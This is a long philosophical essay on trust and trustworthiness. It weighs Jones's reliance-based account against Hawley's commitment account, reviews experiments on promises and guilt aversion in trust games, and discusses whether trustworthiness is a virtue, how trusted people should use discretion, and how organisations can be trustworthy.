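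The rescuers had kept their commitment, because naval procedure was to take officers first, and the veteran knew this. Kirton concludes that trust and betrayal do not always depend on commitment. In his more everyday example, two people agree to a casual sexual relationship with no promise of fidelity, and one of them still feels betrayed on learning that the other has been seeing someone else.

Kirton considers several replies on Hawley's behalf. She could say that the navy had an implicit commitment to rescue the enlisted men too. He thinks this is ad hoc, since it invents a commitment just because somebody trusted, and that it would conflict with the explicit commitment. She could say that the veteran was mistaken about what the navy had committed to do, but the veteran understood this correctly. Or she could say that he felt betrayed although nobody had betrayed him. Kirton answers that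 an account of trust should explain that feeling. His own explanation is that people need to feel secure in their attachments to others and to their group, and the veteran had discovered that his group thought him expendable.

The last of these replies is good if the question is what makes people trustworthy. Kirton himself accepts that the veteran couldn't hold the rescuers accountable for a betrayal. His case shows that people can feel betrayed by someone who has kept every commitment. That is a problem for Hawley's account of trust, but it doesn't show that the rescuers were untrustworthy.

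It isn't obvious that the destroyer's crew were trustworthy, either. The men on the raft could hardly have counted on them more, and Jones would ask how much weight the crew gave to that. A crew who hated leaving the raft, obeyed an order they couldn't refuse and came back as fast as possible would have treated the men's dependence as a compelling reason, though one the order outweighed, while a crew who never thought about the raft again would not. Hawley's account treats the two crews alike, though the difference between them might have mattered to a man in the water nearly as much as the delay did.

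Another of Kirton's examples fits Jones's account. A colleague promises to bring you a CD of the album he has recorded, wrongly believing that you are eager to hear it. If he forgets, he has failed to fulfill a commitment, but Kirton doubts that it ever bound him, because you didn't care. On Jones's account, he had nothing to respond to, because you weren't counting on the CD.

D'Cruz offers a counterexample to Hawley's definition of distrust. A financier buys insurance that will pay out if certain borrowers default on their loans. He believes that the borrowers have a commitment to repay, and he isn't relying on them to meet it, so by this definition he distrusts them. But he hopes they will default, and it seems odd to say that he distrusts people whose failure would make him rich. D'Cruz suggests that distrust also requires a threat, since it may be essentially defensive.

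Hawley says of a similar case that a confidence trickster who relies on his victim to send him money doesn't trust her, because he knows the victim has no genuine commitment to pay. This answer doesn't work for the financier, because the borrowers' commitments are genuine. In *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, Tallant (2017) responds to other counterexamples by proposing that non-reliance counts as distrust only when it comes from doubts about whether the person can be relied on. That doesn't help here either, since the financier doubts that the borrowers can be relied on and is betting that they can't. Hawley could accept that he distrusts the borrowers and happens to be pleased about it. In any case, her account of trustworthiness survives, because borrowers who could repay and don't are untrustworthy whatever the financier feels.

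Tallant's repair was aimed at cases like this one. Ethel is going on holiday, and Alice promises to water her plants. Ethel then asks Alistair to do it instead, because he has been having a hard time and she thinks getting out of the house would do him good. Ethel isn't relying on Alice to keep her promise, but she doesn't distrust her, and in fact trusts her completely.

Joshua Kelsall goes further and takes reliance out of the definition of trust. In *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, he proposes that to trust someone is roughly to believe that she would keep her commitment if you relied on her to keep it. Ethel believes this of Alice, so she trusts Alice no matter who waters the plants. This change brings the commitment account closer to Jones's account of trustworthiness in one respect. Both are now hypothetical, since Jones defines trustworthiness by what B would do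 if A counted on her. Kelsall's account would match hers more closely if it referred to reliance where it refers to commitment.

### Being counted on without agreeing to it

Jones still has to account for the dinner example. If Hawley would feel bound to cook once she knew that her partner was counting on it, she is trustworthy to him about dinner under Jones's definition, and he gets her to cook without asking. If she would not, she is not trustworthy about dinner, which sounds like a criticism even though she has done nothing wrong.

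Jones can use the first possibility, because it helps to explain why people dislike unwelcome trust. D'Cruz remarks that making something a matter of trust can be an undue imposition. If reliance moved us only when we had agreed to it, we could ignore unwelcome reliance, and Hawley wouldn't need to mind what her partner was counting on. It is an imposition because many of us are moved even by reliance we never invited. Hawley can say that people are afraid of slipping into an implicit commitment, and sometimes they are. But we can also resent being counted on for a single evening, which is too short for a commitment to develop.

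The second possibility is harder for Jones to accommodate. D'Cruz, following Hawley, points out that someone may prefer not to be trusted about something without wanting to be distrusted about it. Hawley's account allows for this because someone who has made no commitment is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy in that respect. Jones could allow for it too by reserving "untrustworthy" for people who ignore reliance they ought to have responded to, rather than applying it to everyone who doesn't meet her definition of trustworthiness. But then she would need to say when people ought to respond.

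This is close to a complaint that Hawley makes, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about theories on which trusting someone involves expecting her to act as she should. Her complaint is that they don't specify when this expectation is appropriate. The title of Jones's chapter *'But I Was Counting On You!'* (2017) is the sort of protest that needs an answer here, since Hawley's partner could make it on the evening when there is no dinner. The encyclopedia cites the chapter as a defence of the view that trustworthy people respond to being counted on, and also for the worry that some theories moralise trust by requiring a moral motive. So Jones presumably wouldn't say that the protest is fair only when morality requires a response.

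Hawley's commitments can be trivial, and Kelp and Simion's obligations can belong to a thief, so Jones may be able to use either to explain when people are entitled to complain, and keep her own account of what a trustworthy person is like. Two other proposals would also fit. Clark (2024) thinks you are obliged to respond to someone's reliance because you have offered them your reliability as a reason to act. Kelsall says that people can justifiably expect more of you than they would of an object only if you have accepted their dependence, at least implicitly. On any of these views, Hawley's partner can't fairly say "But I was counting on you!", because Hawley has neither offered nor agreed to cook.

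Jones and Hawley would probably both advise the cook to speak up early. Jones would call this signalling where one can't be counted on. For Hawley, it prevents an implicit commitment, which habits and shared expectations can create if we don't warn people not to rely on us. The two accounts differ about a cook who says nothing for years. Hawley would have to decide whether the habit had become a commitment, and it is difficult to see why it would be one after a thousand dinners if it wasn't after ten.

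Jones would look at what is at stake tonight. Suppose the partner has just come home from hospital and can't stand at the stove. Nobody has promised him dinner, and last week he could have cooked for himself. Most people would think that counting on dinner now gives him a claim on the cook that it didn't give him then. Kelp and Simion could reply that his illness has created an obligation to look after him, whether or not he is counting on it, and in a couple this is probably true. Testing whether reliance moves people by itself requires separating it from need, affection and promises, which experimenters have tried to do with strangers and small sums of money.

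## Whether being relied on moves people: the experiments

In "The Empowering Theory of Trust" (2017), Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit argue that openly relying on someone can make her more reliable. They think it gives her a reason to do what you are counting on her to do. It may also strengthen her ability to act on such reasons, because she can see that someone thinks her capable of it. For example, a baker might give the keys to a sixteen-year-old who is often late and ask her to open the shop on Saturday. If McGeer and Pettit are right, his asking makes her more likely to get up in time, and her past lateness is a poor guide to whether she will.

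Jones doesn't need to claim this much. Her definition could be correct even if hardly anyone were trustworthy. But her optimism about large cities depends on strangers responding to one another's reliance. If reliance by itself almost never moved anyone, that optimism would be misplaced, and encouraging people to respond to reliance would probably achieve little.

An ideal test would change only whether others are counting on a person, and keep promises, payoffs and needs the same. If she does more for people who are counting on her, even when she has promised them nothing and nobody will ever find out, that would support Jones. If she does more only for people she has made a promise to, however much they are counting on it, that would favor commitment accounts such as Hawley's. If she stops doing more once nobody can reward or punish her, she was probably acting from self-interest, the motive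 in Hardin's account. No single experiment tests all of this, but several test part of it.

### Judging people who let others down

Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz (2021), in *Perceiving commitments*, asked whether people think someone's reliance can bind another person who hasn't promised anything. In their first study, 364 online volunteers read a story about two friends driving to the seaside. Ashley offers to pick Beth up at seven, Beth insists on nine, and they quarrel. That evening Beth changes her mind and messages Ashley that she will be ready at seven. In one version, Ashley replies that she will come at seven. In another, the messaging app shows that Ashley has read the message, but she doesn't reply. In the third, she never receives it. In every version, Ashley switches off her alarm and arrives at nine.

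Participants thought Ashley had behaved much worse if she had received the message. They were also more annoyed with her and less keen to go on another trip with her. Whether she had replied made no significant difference to any of these answers.

This seems to be just what Jones would expect, but the story has a flaw. Ashley had already offered to come at seven and repeated the offer during the quarrel. Hawley could say that Beth's message accepted a standing offer, so Ashley was committed as soon as she read it.

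The second study avoids this problem. Betty, on her way to a workshop in New York, emails her co-presenter Ann and asks her to bring an old analysis. Ann has not offered to help. The 123 participants again judged Ann more harshly if she had opened the email and not brought the analysis than if she had never seen the email, and again, whether she replied made no significant difference. But only 71 of them read the two versions in which Ann saw the email, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of replying.

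A third study, with 81 participants, found almost no effect. In its story, Jenny, who is shy, decides to go to an office party because she has seen Lisa carrying wine to it, but Lisa then goes off to meet an old friend. More than a quarter of participants misunderstood what Lisa knew, and Bonalumi and colleagues suspect that this confusion and the small sample explain the result. When they told 238 people a new story in photographs, using eye contact to show that both characters knew about the reliance, the earlier pattern of blame returned.

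These studies count against the view that people see a commitment only where someone has made a promise or done something that conventionally counts as one. Hawley doesn't hold that view, since she allows for implicit commitments, and the results fit her account about as well as they fit Jones's. The studies also don't separate the effect of reliance from that of a simple request. When Ann hasn't seen the email, she knows neither that Betty is counting on the analysis nor that Betty wants it. To isolate reliance, we would need a further version in which Ann reads that Betty would like the analysis but has a good substitute ready. If participants blamed Ann less for forgetting it in that version, Betty's reliance would explain some of the blame in the original.

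### Five flights of stairs

Hawley's partner relies on her to cook dinner, though she never undertook to, and it is hard to say when such a habit becomes a commitment. In *Cueing implicit commitment*, Bonalumi, Isella and Michael asked several hundred people about a similar case. You and a colleague, Pam, have spent your coffee break chatting on a balcony every day, though you never agreed to. One day Pam doesn't turn up, and the question is whether she owes you an explanation.

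On a scale from 0 to 5, people who read that the habit had lasted three years gave an average answer of 3.1, compared with 2.1 for those who read that it had lasted three days. Answers to a second story were lower, but the gap was almost the same (2.3 compared with 1.4). Most people apparently think Pam owes you a bit more as time goes on, rather than that her obligation begins on a particular day. Even after three years, they don't think she owes you very much.

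Effort also made a difference. In another version, your office has moved, and you now climb five flights of stairs to reach the balcony. Participants agreed more strongly that Pam owed you an apology in this version than when your new office was just round the corner (2.4 against 1.9). The climb is a sign that you were expecting her, and it also means you lose more if she doesn't come. The result fits Jones's view, but someone who cares only about how much you lost would give the same answers.

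Nearly all of these questions asked participants to imagine being the person waiting on the balcony. The answers show what people think others owe them, while Jones's claim is about what moves the person they are waiting for. One question asked participants to imagine being Pam, who has found a spa offering free admission until four o'clock and whose phone is flat. They were asked how long they would wait in the car park for the phone to charge so that they could text their colleague. People said about four minutes if the colleague had climbed the stairs and three if she hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was even smaller with the second story.

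Bonalumi and colleagues describe some behavioural evidence from an earlier experiment by Székely and Michael, in which pairs played a version of the computer game Snake that became more and more boring. People played longer when they had signs that their partner was working hard. They may have felt that they couldn't let their partner down, but they may also have taken the partner's effort as a sign that the game was worth playing.

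### A game with a hidden choice

Economists study conduct by paying people according to what they choose. In a trust game, one player can keep a safe sum or put the outcome in another player's hands. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play this version once, in anonymous pairs:

| A (the truster) | B (the trusted party) | A receives | B receives |
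|---|---|---|---|
| Out | No effect | $5 | $5 |
| In | Don't Roll | $0 | $14 |
| In | Roll | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

If B cares only about money, she won't roll, and if A foresees this, he will stay out. They then get $5 each, though both could have expected $10. The die also protects B's reputation, because an A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B cheated him or rolled a 1.

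Even so, 20 of the 45 B's (44%) chose to roll. Hardin's motive can't explain this, since there was no relationship to continue. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat with a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that students rolled to look good to the experimenters. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. Ordinary self-interest therefore doesn't explain everything people do for strangers.

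Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty if they give others less than those others expected. Let *t* be B's best guess at how likely A thinks she is to roll. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B thinks A expects about 10*t* dollars. If she doesn't roll, he gets nothing, and she believes she has disappointed him by that amount. Let *g* be how much each dollar of his disappointment bothers her. Not rolling is then worth 14 − 10*gt* to her, and rolling is worth 10, so she rolls if *gt* is greater than 0.4. Someone who minds each dollar of A's disappointment half as much as losing a dollar herself (*g* = 0.5) will roll only if she thinks A is more than 80% confident that she will.

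The theory predicts that B's who think A considers a roll more likely will roll more often, and they did. Without messages, B's who rolled guessed on average that A's put the chance of a roll at 54%, while those who didn't roll guessed 40%. Letting B send A a written message first raised the share who rolled from 44% to 67%. Across this treatment and a similar one with a safer alternative for A, Charness and Dufwenberg found that 79% of the B's who had promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who hadn't promised.

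Another result is less encouraging for the idea that reliance moves people. When A could write to B instead, only 39% of B's rolled, slightly fewer than with no messages. If showing reliance makes others more responsive, as McGeer and Pettit suggest, we might have expected a rise. But a note from an anonymous student is a weak way of showing reliance, and B chose without knowing whether A had gone in.

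The other result comes from games in which staying out paid each player $7, so an A who went in was risking more on B. Yet the share of B's who rolled fell, from 44% to 25% without messages and from 67% to 49% with them. The evidence for these differences is not strong, and B also had less reason to be grateful, since A's going in gained her $3 rather than $5 if she rolled. Still, nothing here suggests that B's took into account how much A had risked.

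### Somebody else's promise

The link between guesses and choices in these games has a simpler explanation. A student who has decided to roll may assume that most people would, and that A players expect it. Her choice would then explain her guess, not the reverse. Charness and Dufwenberg accept that their design can't exclude this. It also can't separate the two effects of a promise, which commits B and raises A's expectations at the same time.

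Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two effects by switching partners. In the experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if the computer picked them. The computer then picked one student from each pair to choose whether to roll, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. Before they chose, the computer replaced the recipient in half the pairs with one from another pair. The student choosing knew about the switch, but the recipient did not.

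Suppose Eva promises Max that she will roll, and Nils makes the same promise to Lena. Eva is then switched to Lena and has to decide whether to roll for her. She can see from Lena's messages that Lena has received a promise, so she knows that Lena's hopes are as high as Max's. The only difference is that Eva made her own promise to Max. If she wants to avoid disappointing people, she should roll for Lena just as she would for Max, but if she wants to keep her word, she has no special reason to roll for Lena.

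People in Eva's position rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, 54% of the time for a new recipient who had received someone else's promise, and 52% of the time for a new recipient who had received no promise. They knew that recipients without a promise expected less, but they treated both groups of new recipients almost the same.

This is the best evidence for commitment in any of these experiments. (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa qualify it slightly in *Promises and Partner-Switch* (2020), arguing that because both students could make promises, Vanberg was really testing informal agreements.) Vanberg's result counts less against Jones than against guilt aversion, however, because expecting something isn't the same as counting on it. Lena's only choice was a guess that paid a few cents, so she hadn't given up or arranged anything on the assumption that someone would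 roll. If she was counting on anyone in particular, it was Nils, and Jones asks only that Eva respond to people who count on *her*.

The result does limit what Jones can claim for the 54% who rolled anyway. They gave up four euros for a stranger to whom they had promised nothing, but they did so about as often for people who expected little. They were probably being fair or generous rather than responding to anyone's expectations.

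### Expecting more and expecting less

In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) objected that Vanberg had changed people's expectations only by breaking the link between the promiser and the person she promised. They changed expectations while keeping that link. In their experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a game in which B sends A a message, and A then chooses between taking a safe $2 and continuing the game. If A continues, B may be able to give him up to $12, which would cost her up to $4.

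A random device determines whether B can give anything. The chance that she can is five in six with a reliable device and one in six with an unreliable one. Both players learn which device they have, but only B learns whether she can give. If A believes a promise of the full $12, A expects about $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. B made her promise before knowing which device they would get, so her commitment is the same in both cases.

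Among B's who were able to give, those who had promised something gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. They gave more when A expected more, so the promise alone can't fully explain how much they gave. Among B's who had sent no message, or one without a promise, the amounts did not differ significantly between the devices. Ederer and Stremitzer call this conditional guilt aversion, because other people's expectations seem to matter to us mainly when we have encouraged them ourselves.

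That would fit Clark's suggestion that we owe people a response when we have offered them our reliability. We might also expect it if Jones and Hawley were each describing part of how promises work. But the evidence that expectations matter only after a promise is weaker than the evidence that they matter after one. The students chose whether to promise, and those who did may already have been more sensitive to other people's expectations. The device's effect was also not significantly larger after a promise than after a friendly message without one.

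The sixty-cent effect was small, less than a tenth of what the promisers gave, and Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of the students had no aversion to guilt. It is also not clear that Jones should want the effect to be larger. An A with the unreliable device has still given up his safe $2, and Jones thinks people can count on things they seriously doubt will happen. A trustworthy B who finds that she can pay him after all would presumably do so, even though he had almost given up hope.

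### The reason behind a choice

A student who rolls may be thinking that A is counting on her, that she gave her word, that ten dollars is enough, and/or that she would feel bad if she kept all the money. The experimenter sees the same choice in each case. By changing what A expects and watching what B does, Ederer and Stremitzer can show that A's expectations made a difference, but not whether B took them as a reason in Jones's sense.

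Guilt makes this especially difficult. If B rolls only to avoid feeling guilty, she uses A's reliance only to predict when she would feel guilty, as Trifonov used the colonel's expectations to work out how to profit. Jones's test for fear suggests a similar test for guilt. If B would happily keep the money given a pill that would make her forget the game, A's reliance was never her reason for rolling. But people don't usually feel guilty about letting someone down unless they already think it matters. For many people in B's position, then, guilt may result from taking A's reliance seriously rather than substitute for it. Vanberg makes a related point that someone who keeps a promise to avoid guilt would perhaps feel guilty about breaking it because she thinks she ought to keep it.

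The games therefore support Hawley better than Jones on how people behave, while the stories about Ann and Pam show that people blame others for ignoring reliance even when nobody had promised to honour it. A fairer test of Jones's account would compare A's who have given something up because they assumed B would come through with A's who need the money just as much but have made no plans. B would have promised nothing to either, would know which kind of A she was facing, and would have the same amount to gain or lose in both cases.

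## Conflicting reliance, discretion and whether trustworthiness is a virtue

Jones would like more people to respond to being counted on, but she doesn't think that doing so is a virtue. Nancy Potter thinks trustworthiness is a virtue, and in her dissertation, *Trustworthiness* (1994), she modelled it on Aristotle's virtues of character. In *How Can I Be Trusted?* (2002), she adds that trust is as much about taking responsibility as about taking risks, and that it always involves power.

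According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a trustworthy person's character leads them to take care of what others entrust to them, and that their care is "neither excessive nor deficient". Aristotle thought each virtue lay between two faults, as courage lies between recklessness and cowardice. Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple, cared too much in this sense, while a babysitter who watches television as the baby cries cares too little.

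This can't mean honouring all trust, because someone might trust you to hide a murder, or a mere acquaintance might trust you to be a close friend. Potter argues that the right response depends on your relationship to the truster and on the other virtues you ought to have, such as justice and compassion. She distinguishes this "full" trustworthiness, which extends to everyone, from "specific" trustworthiness, which belongs to particular relationships. A dentist who takes care only with her private patients is specifically trustworthy towards them but not fully trustworthy.

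### Jones's case against

Jones notes in *From Trust to Trustworthiness* that trustworthiness isn't on the classical lists of virtues, but she thinks the usual reasons for leaving it off are weak. One reason is that it can serve bad ends, since criminals do more harm when they can count on each other. It may then be right to betray someone's trust, or even to invite trust in order to betray it. But courage can also serve bad ends, as when a bank robber is brave. If we say that courage in an unjust cause isn't true courage, we should accept the same defence of trustworthiness. Honesty has a similar problem. A spy inside a genocidal army has to lie constantly, and may build a reputation for honesty so that the officers will believe him, yet he can still claim to be an honest man.

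Another worry is that we may turn down trust we never asked for. Jones sees no fault in this if we tell the other person we are turning it down, as richly trustworthy people do.

Competence is a more serious difficulty. A virtue is supposed to be a stable excellence of character, but even a generous person can be trustworthy only in the things she is good at. Honesty also takes competence, such as the tact to distinguish a truthful remark from a rude one. But that competence is part of the virtue, so lacking it is a moral shortcoming, while being unable to rewire a house is not. A defender could reply that someone who admits she can't do wiring has been trustworthy about it. Jones thinks this reply may work, so she doesn't rest her case on competence.

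Jones's main argument compares what different virtues can require. Justice can require us to lie or to let down someone who is counting on us. But Jones thinks it makes no sense to say that honesty requires a lie, whereas trustworthiness can require us to let someone down. For example, a spy's commanders are counting on him to help carry out a genocide, while the liberation army he spies for is counting on him to help stop it. He can be trustworthy to one side only by being untrustworthy to the other.

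The contrast with honesty seems right. You can avoid lying to anyone, if necessary by saying nothing, but you may sometimes have to let someone down, because other people decide what they count on you for.

Jones also contrasts the spy with a benevolent person who can't afford to help two people at once. More money would solve the benevolent person's problem, but nothing would let the spy both advance the genocide and stop it. This contrast is less convincing, because money can't resolve every conflict in benevolence either. If two friends apply for the same job and each wants your help to get it, they can't both succeed, yet we don't conclude that benevolence isn't a virtue. You can wish them both well, and helping one doesn't make you malevolent towards the other.

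Jones's own definition lets her opponents say something similar about most conflicts of reliance. If two people count on you for a lift at the same time, you can treat each person's reliance as a compelling reason to act and still have an excuse for failing one of them, so you may be trustworthy to both. The spy has no such excuse, because he never gave his commanders' reliance any weight and encouraged it only to exploit it. Jones needs a case as extreme as his because ordinary clashes between promises and appointments wouldn't prove her point.

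### Loyalty, and what Potter could reply

Loyalty appeared on many classical lists of virtues, so someone might argue that trustworthiness can also be a virtue even if it sometimes conflicts with itself. Jones answers that many people now distrust loyalty because it kept serfs and wives in their place. She thinks it can count as a virtue only if it means keeping faith with a commitment, an idea she takes from the philosopher Josiah Royce, and not blind obedience to the community one happens to belong to. On this view, loyalty can't require disloyalty. If two commitments are incompatible in principle, we have to withdraw from one, and we can't be disloyal to a cause we have abandoned. But the spy can't end his commanders' reliance on him by changing his mind.

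This makes loyalty look simpler than it is. An officer who secretly gives up his commitment but stays at his post will seem disloyal to his comrades, and they have a point, because he made the commitment to them. If loyalty requires him to tell them he has withdrawn, then it depends partly on other people's expectations after all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a slightly different argument from the one in Jones's published article. On this version, if trustworthiness were a virtue, untrustworthiness would be a vice. Nothing can require us to exhibit a vice, but we can be required to be untrustworthy, so trustworthiness isn't a virtue. The encyclopedia suggests two replies for Potter. She could say that the spy disappoints his commanders' trust without being untrustworthy, or that he is untrustworthy in the specific sense but not the full one.

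It is hard to believe that the spy merely disappoints people he has spent years deceiving. The other reply is better, because a person of good character, with a proper sense of justice, might treat the commanders just as the spy does. But this reply depends mostly on justice. A spy planted among the liberators by the genocidal army would face the same conflict, and he couldn't tell from his responsiveness to reliance that he was on the wrong side.

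In a note to the draft, Jones says that Potter's full trustworthiness requires particular egalitarian values, so it describes being trustworthy to people who share them. This seems slightly unfair, since someone who doesn't share those values could still safely leave his children with someone who does. But Potter does seem to be describing a good person, and responding to reliance is only one part of being good. Jones wants a concept that also covers people who are less good, partly because most people are less good than that. We sometimes want to be able to count on a colleague for something that isn't admirable, such as covering for us while we are at the beach. Jones thinks we care about trustworthiness partly because it resists moralising.

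These views are compatible, because full trustworthiness can be a virtue even if the quality Jones defines is not. Much of the disagreement is about which of the two should be called "trustworthiness".

### Does the argument reach rich trustworthiness?

Jones asks whether *rich* trustworthiness is a virtue, but the spy's conflict is about whom to let down, which concerns basic trustworthiness. Someone could accept her argument about basic trustworthiness and still say that the habit of signalling accurately is a virtue. Accurate signals don't contradict one another. If a translator tells one client early enough that she is free on Monday and another that she isn't, they won't both count on her that day. In this respect, rich trustworthiness looks a lot like honesty.

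Keeping one person's secret can require signalling falsely to another. Suppose your sister tells you in confidence that she is about to leave her husband. He asks you whether anything is wrong, and he is counting on you to tell him. If you reply that he can't count on you to talk about your sister, he will guess. To keep her secret, you may have to let him go on believing that you would tell him. The spy is in the same position. Jones says that the richly trustworthy don't give false signals about who can trust them, but she makes an exception for the spy, although she later uses his case to show that trustworthiness isn't a virtue.

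So her argument does apply to rich trustworthiness, but only where one person's reliance on us requires us to mislead another. Such cases are far fewer than those in which people count on us for incompatible things, and people who seldom keep secrets may rarely face them.

Deciding what to say to your brother-in-law also takes judgement. *Trustworthiness as a virtue*, a thesis that agrees with Potter's conclusion, treats such judgement as central. It compares a trusted person's discretion with practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to see what a situation calls for, and argues that discretion is what makes someone virtuously trustworthy. This argument leaves open what good discretion consists in.

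### When the instructions run out

Baier noticed that trusting people means leaving them some discretion, but she didn't say what standard they should follow in using it. Shemmer tries to supply one. Suppose you agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours. You warn them that half an hour after they're due back, you must catch a train to an important meeting in London. The two hours pass, they haven't come back, and you can't reach them. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour you don't know very well, or take her with you.

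Better instructions wouldn't remove the problem. In Shemmer's other main example, Limor asks Deedee to deliver a parcel to the Clarkes at 39 Marlborough Road. The Clarkes may have moved three doors down or to Dubai, or a trembling child may answer the door and say her parents never came home last night. Limor can't foresee everything, and even a catch-all rule such as "if you can't deliver it, bring it back" can go badly wrong. For example, someone might attach a time bomb to the parcel, with just enough time left for Deedee to get it back to Limor.

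Shemmer considers five standards for what a trustworthy person does in such circumstances:

- Anything she does is as trustworthy as anything else.
- She completes the task as best she can.
- She does what morality requires.
- She does whatever is best for the truster's well-being.
- She does what the truster would have wanted, in order to achieve the truster's aim, if the truster had thought about the situation.

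Shemmer thinks Deedee can't do just anything with a parcel she is unable to deliver and still be trustworthy, even though she promised only to deliver it. In Shemmer's example, Limor, who lives in Tokyo, asks Deedee to buy expensive flowers for Samir in Jerusalem. On the way, Deedee learns that Samir has died. The florist has closed for good and the flowers wouldn't survive the trip to Tokyo, so she throws them away and goes to the cinema. Shemmer thinks this is untrustworthy, because Deedee could have taken the flowers to Samir's children or given them to charity. Commitment accounts don't settle such cases either. Hawley says we should honour the spirit of our commitments, which would stop you from selling the baby but doesn't help you choose between the neighbour and London.

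Doing as much of the task as possible can also be wrong. Your boss sends you to buy four pastries for four important guests, and the bakery has only three left. If you know that the guest who goes without will take offence, it is better to buy none.

Shemmer argues against the moral standard with a case adapted from *The Godfather*. Michael Corleone sends Al Neri to kill a rival, and a police car turns up and prevents it. Morally, Neri should give up the murder and report the plan, but doing so would hardly make him trustworthy to Corleone. Perhaps this only shows what is wrong with trust among murderers, but the babysitting case raises a separate difficulty. The neighbour and the train to London may be equally acceptable morally, yet surely the parents' preferences should still matter.

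The well-being standard fails in a case where Deedee buys yogurt for Limor, who is ill at home. Limor asks for one with 3% fat, but the shop has only fat-free and 5%. Deedee buys the fat-free one because it is healthier, even though she knows that Limor dislikes it and would prefer the 5%. Shemmer thinks Deedee isn't being trustworthy, even if she is right about Limor's health. People who manage trusts do have to act in the best interests of the beneficiary, such as a dying parent's child, but they do so because the parent who set up the trust wanted it.

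### What the truster would have wanted

Doing what the truster would have wanted gives better answers in all these cases, but it could demand far too much. If the Clarkes' house turns out to be forty miles away instead of three, Limor might well want Deedee to drive there anyway. Shemmer therefore sets an upper limit. If Deedee would have refused a forty-mile trip when Limor first asked, refusing it now doesn't count against her trustworthiness.

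Shemmer makes the test account for changes since then, so if Deedee has broken her leg, she can ask what she would have agreed to had she known she would break it. The refusal must also make sense given her own concerns, and it can't come from prejudice against Limor. If the limit rules out what Limor would most have wanted, Deedee should do whatever Limor would have liked next best.

The truster's wishes can be foolish, too. Dora, already drunk, gives Frieda her car keys at the start of a party and says she will stop drinking. She doesn't, and at the end of the night she asks for the keys back. Frieda might do what a wiser Dora would want, but this approach can easily become presumptuous. Suppose a friend asks you to post his application for a philosophy job, but someone has smashed the postbox. You shouldn't shred the application because a wiser version of him would have chosen another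 career, even if that's true.

Shemmer lets the truster decide how far to idealise her. At the time she trusted us, there were some ways in which she would have wanted us to treat her as wiser. We ask what she would have wanted if she had been wiser in only those ways. Your friend might welcome your better judgement about postboxes but not about his career. Shemmer supposes that Dora would want Frieda to follow a soberer Dora's wishes where her life was at risk.

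That supposition may be too optimistic. Dora was already drunk when she handed over the keys, and she might have insisted even then that Frieda give them back whatever happened. Under the standard, Frieda would then have to return them, unless she can appeal to the upper limit and say she would never have agreed to help a drunk person drive. That would excuse her refusal, but most people would go further and say that refusing was trustworthy.

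The baby case is also a problem for the upper limit. Suppose you would have refused at the outset to do anything after the two hours were up. Applied mechanically, the limit would excuse you for leaving her alone in the house. Shemmer could reply that you implicitly agreed not to leave her alone when you agreed to babysit, so the limit doesn't apply. Shemmer also considers people who should have known that nobody would have trusted them if they had admitted what they would refuse to do. Shemmer thinks they are under more pressure to help but are not required to. This seems too weak if the parents would never have gone out had they known. Jones can say more simply that the parents' counting on you for their daughter's safety is a compelling reason to stay, and that catching a train doesn't outweigh it.

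### Acting as counted on

Jones's published definition has its own gap here, because it refers to "acting as counted on" and your friends had no expectation about what you would do if they didn't return.

Part of the answer is that, as Jones points out, people seldom count on us for just one specific act. Your friends are still counting on you to look after their daughter when the two hours are up. So you can't leave her alone, but you still don't know whether they would prefer the neighbour or London.

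Shemmer's standard helps you choose, and it fits Jones's idea of counting on someone quite well. Your friends went out assuming, perhaps without noticing, that you would handle anything unexpected more or less as they would want. If they had doubted this, they would probably have asked someone else. So in a sense they were counting on you to do what they would have wanted, even though they never imagined what would happen that afternoon.

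The two ideas don't match exactly, because people want many things they aren't counting on. Limor would probably like Samir's children to have the flowers, but after his death none of her plans need depend on where the bouquet goes. On Jones's account, Deedee may then have nothing left to respond to, and throwing the flowers away would be thoughtless or wasteful but not untrustworthy. The case is also awkward for Shemmer, who says that in these circumstances we need to serve only the truster's original aim. If Limor's aim was to give Samir flowers, nobody can achieve it now. To count Deedee's trip to the cinema against her, Shemmer has to describe Limor's aim more broadly, perhaps as showing affection for Samir and his family.

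Jennifer Munt fills the gap differently. In a thesis that shares the title of Jones's draft, *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she argues that a trustworthy person takes the normative expectations that go with a relationship as her reason for acting. You could then ask what people may expect of a friend who is looking after their baby, which is often easier to answer than what these particular parents would have wanted. But if you know that they dislike the neighbour, you should give that more weight than what parents in general may expect. It seems best to treat the ordinary expectations of friendship as evidence of what your friends would want, and to set them aside when you have better evidence.

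Shemmer thinks there is usually a correct answer about what the truster would have wanted, and that trusted people have discretion because this answer is so hard to work out. This explains why we give them some leeway, and why Baier thought a good truster would be forgiving. It also explains why friends tend to be good to trust, since they know more about each other's preferences.

Jones's definition distinguishes lacking competence from failing to take someone's reliance seriously. Suppose you left the baby with the neighbour because you mistakenly thought the parents liked him. You took their reliance seriously, so at worst you lacked some of the competence the job required. Another babysitter might have chosen the same neighbour because he was the first person to answer his door and her train was about to leave. The baby would end up with the same person either way, but the parents would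 have much less reason to ask the second babysitter again.

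## Organisations: being trustworthy and showing it

Parents who leave their daughter at a nursery rely on the organisation as well as its staff. If the nursery has lost its list of children's allergies, children could be harmed even if all the staff care about them. On Jones's definition, a trustworthy person takes someone's reliance as a compelling reason to act, but it isn't obvious what it would mean for an organisation to do that.

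### Staff, rules and reasons

Suppose a patient is waiting for a scan result. The hospital staff may all care that she is waiting, but if it is nobody's job to chase missing results, she may never hear. At another hospital, a bored clerk rings every patient whose result is a week late, because that is his job. Somebody set up this procedure because patients depend on their results, so the hospital seems to be responding to the patient's reliance even though the clerk isn't.

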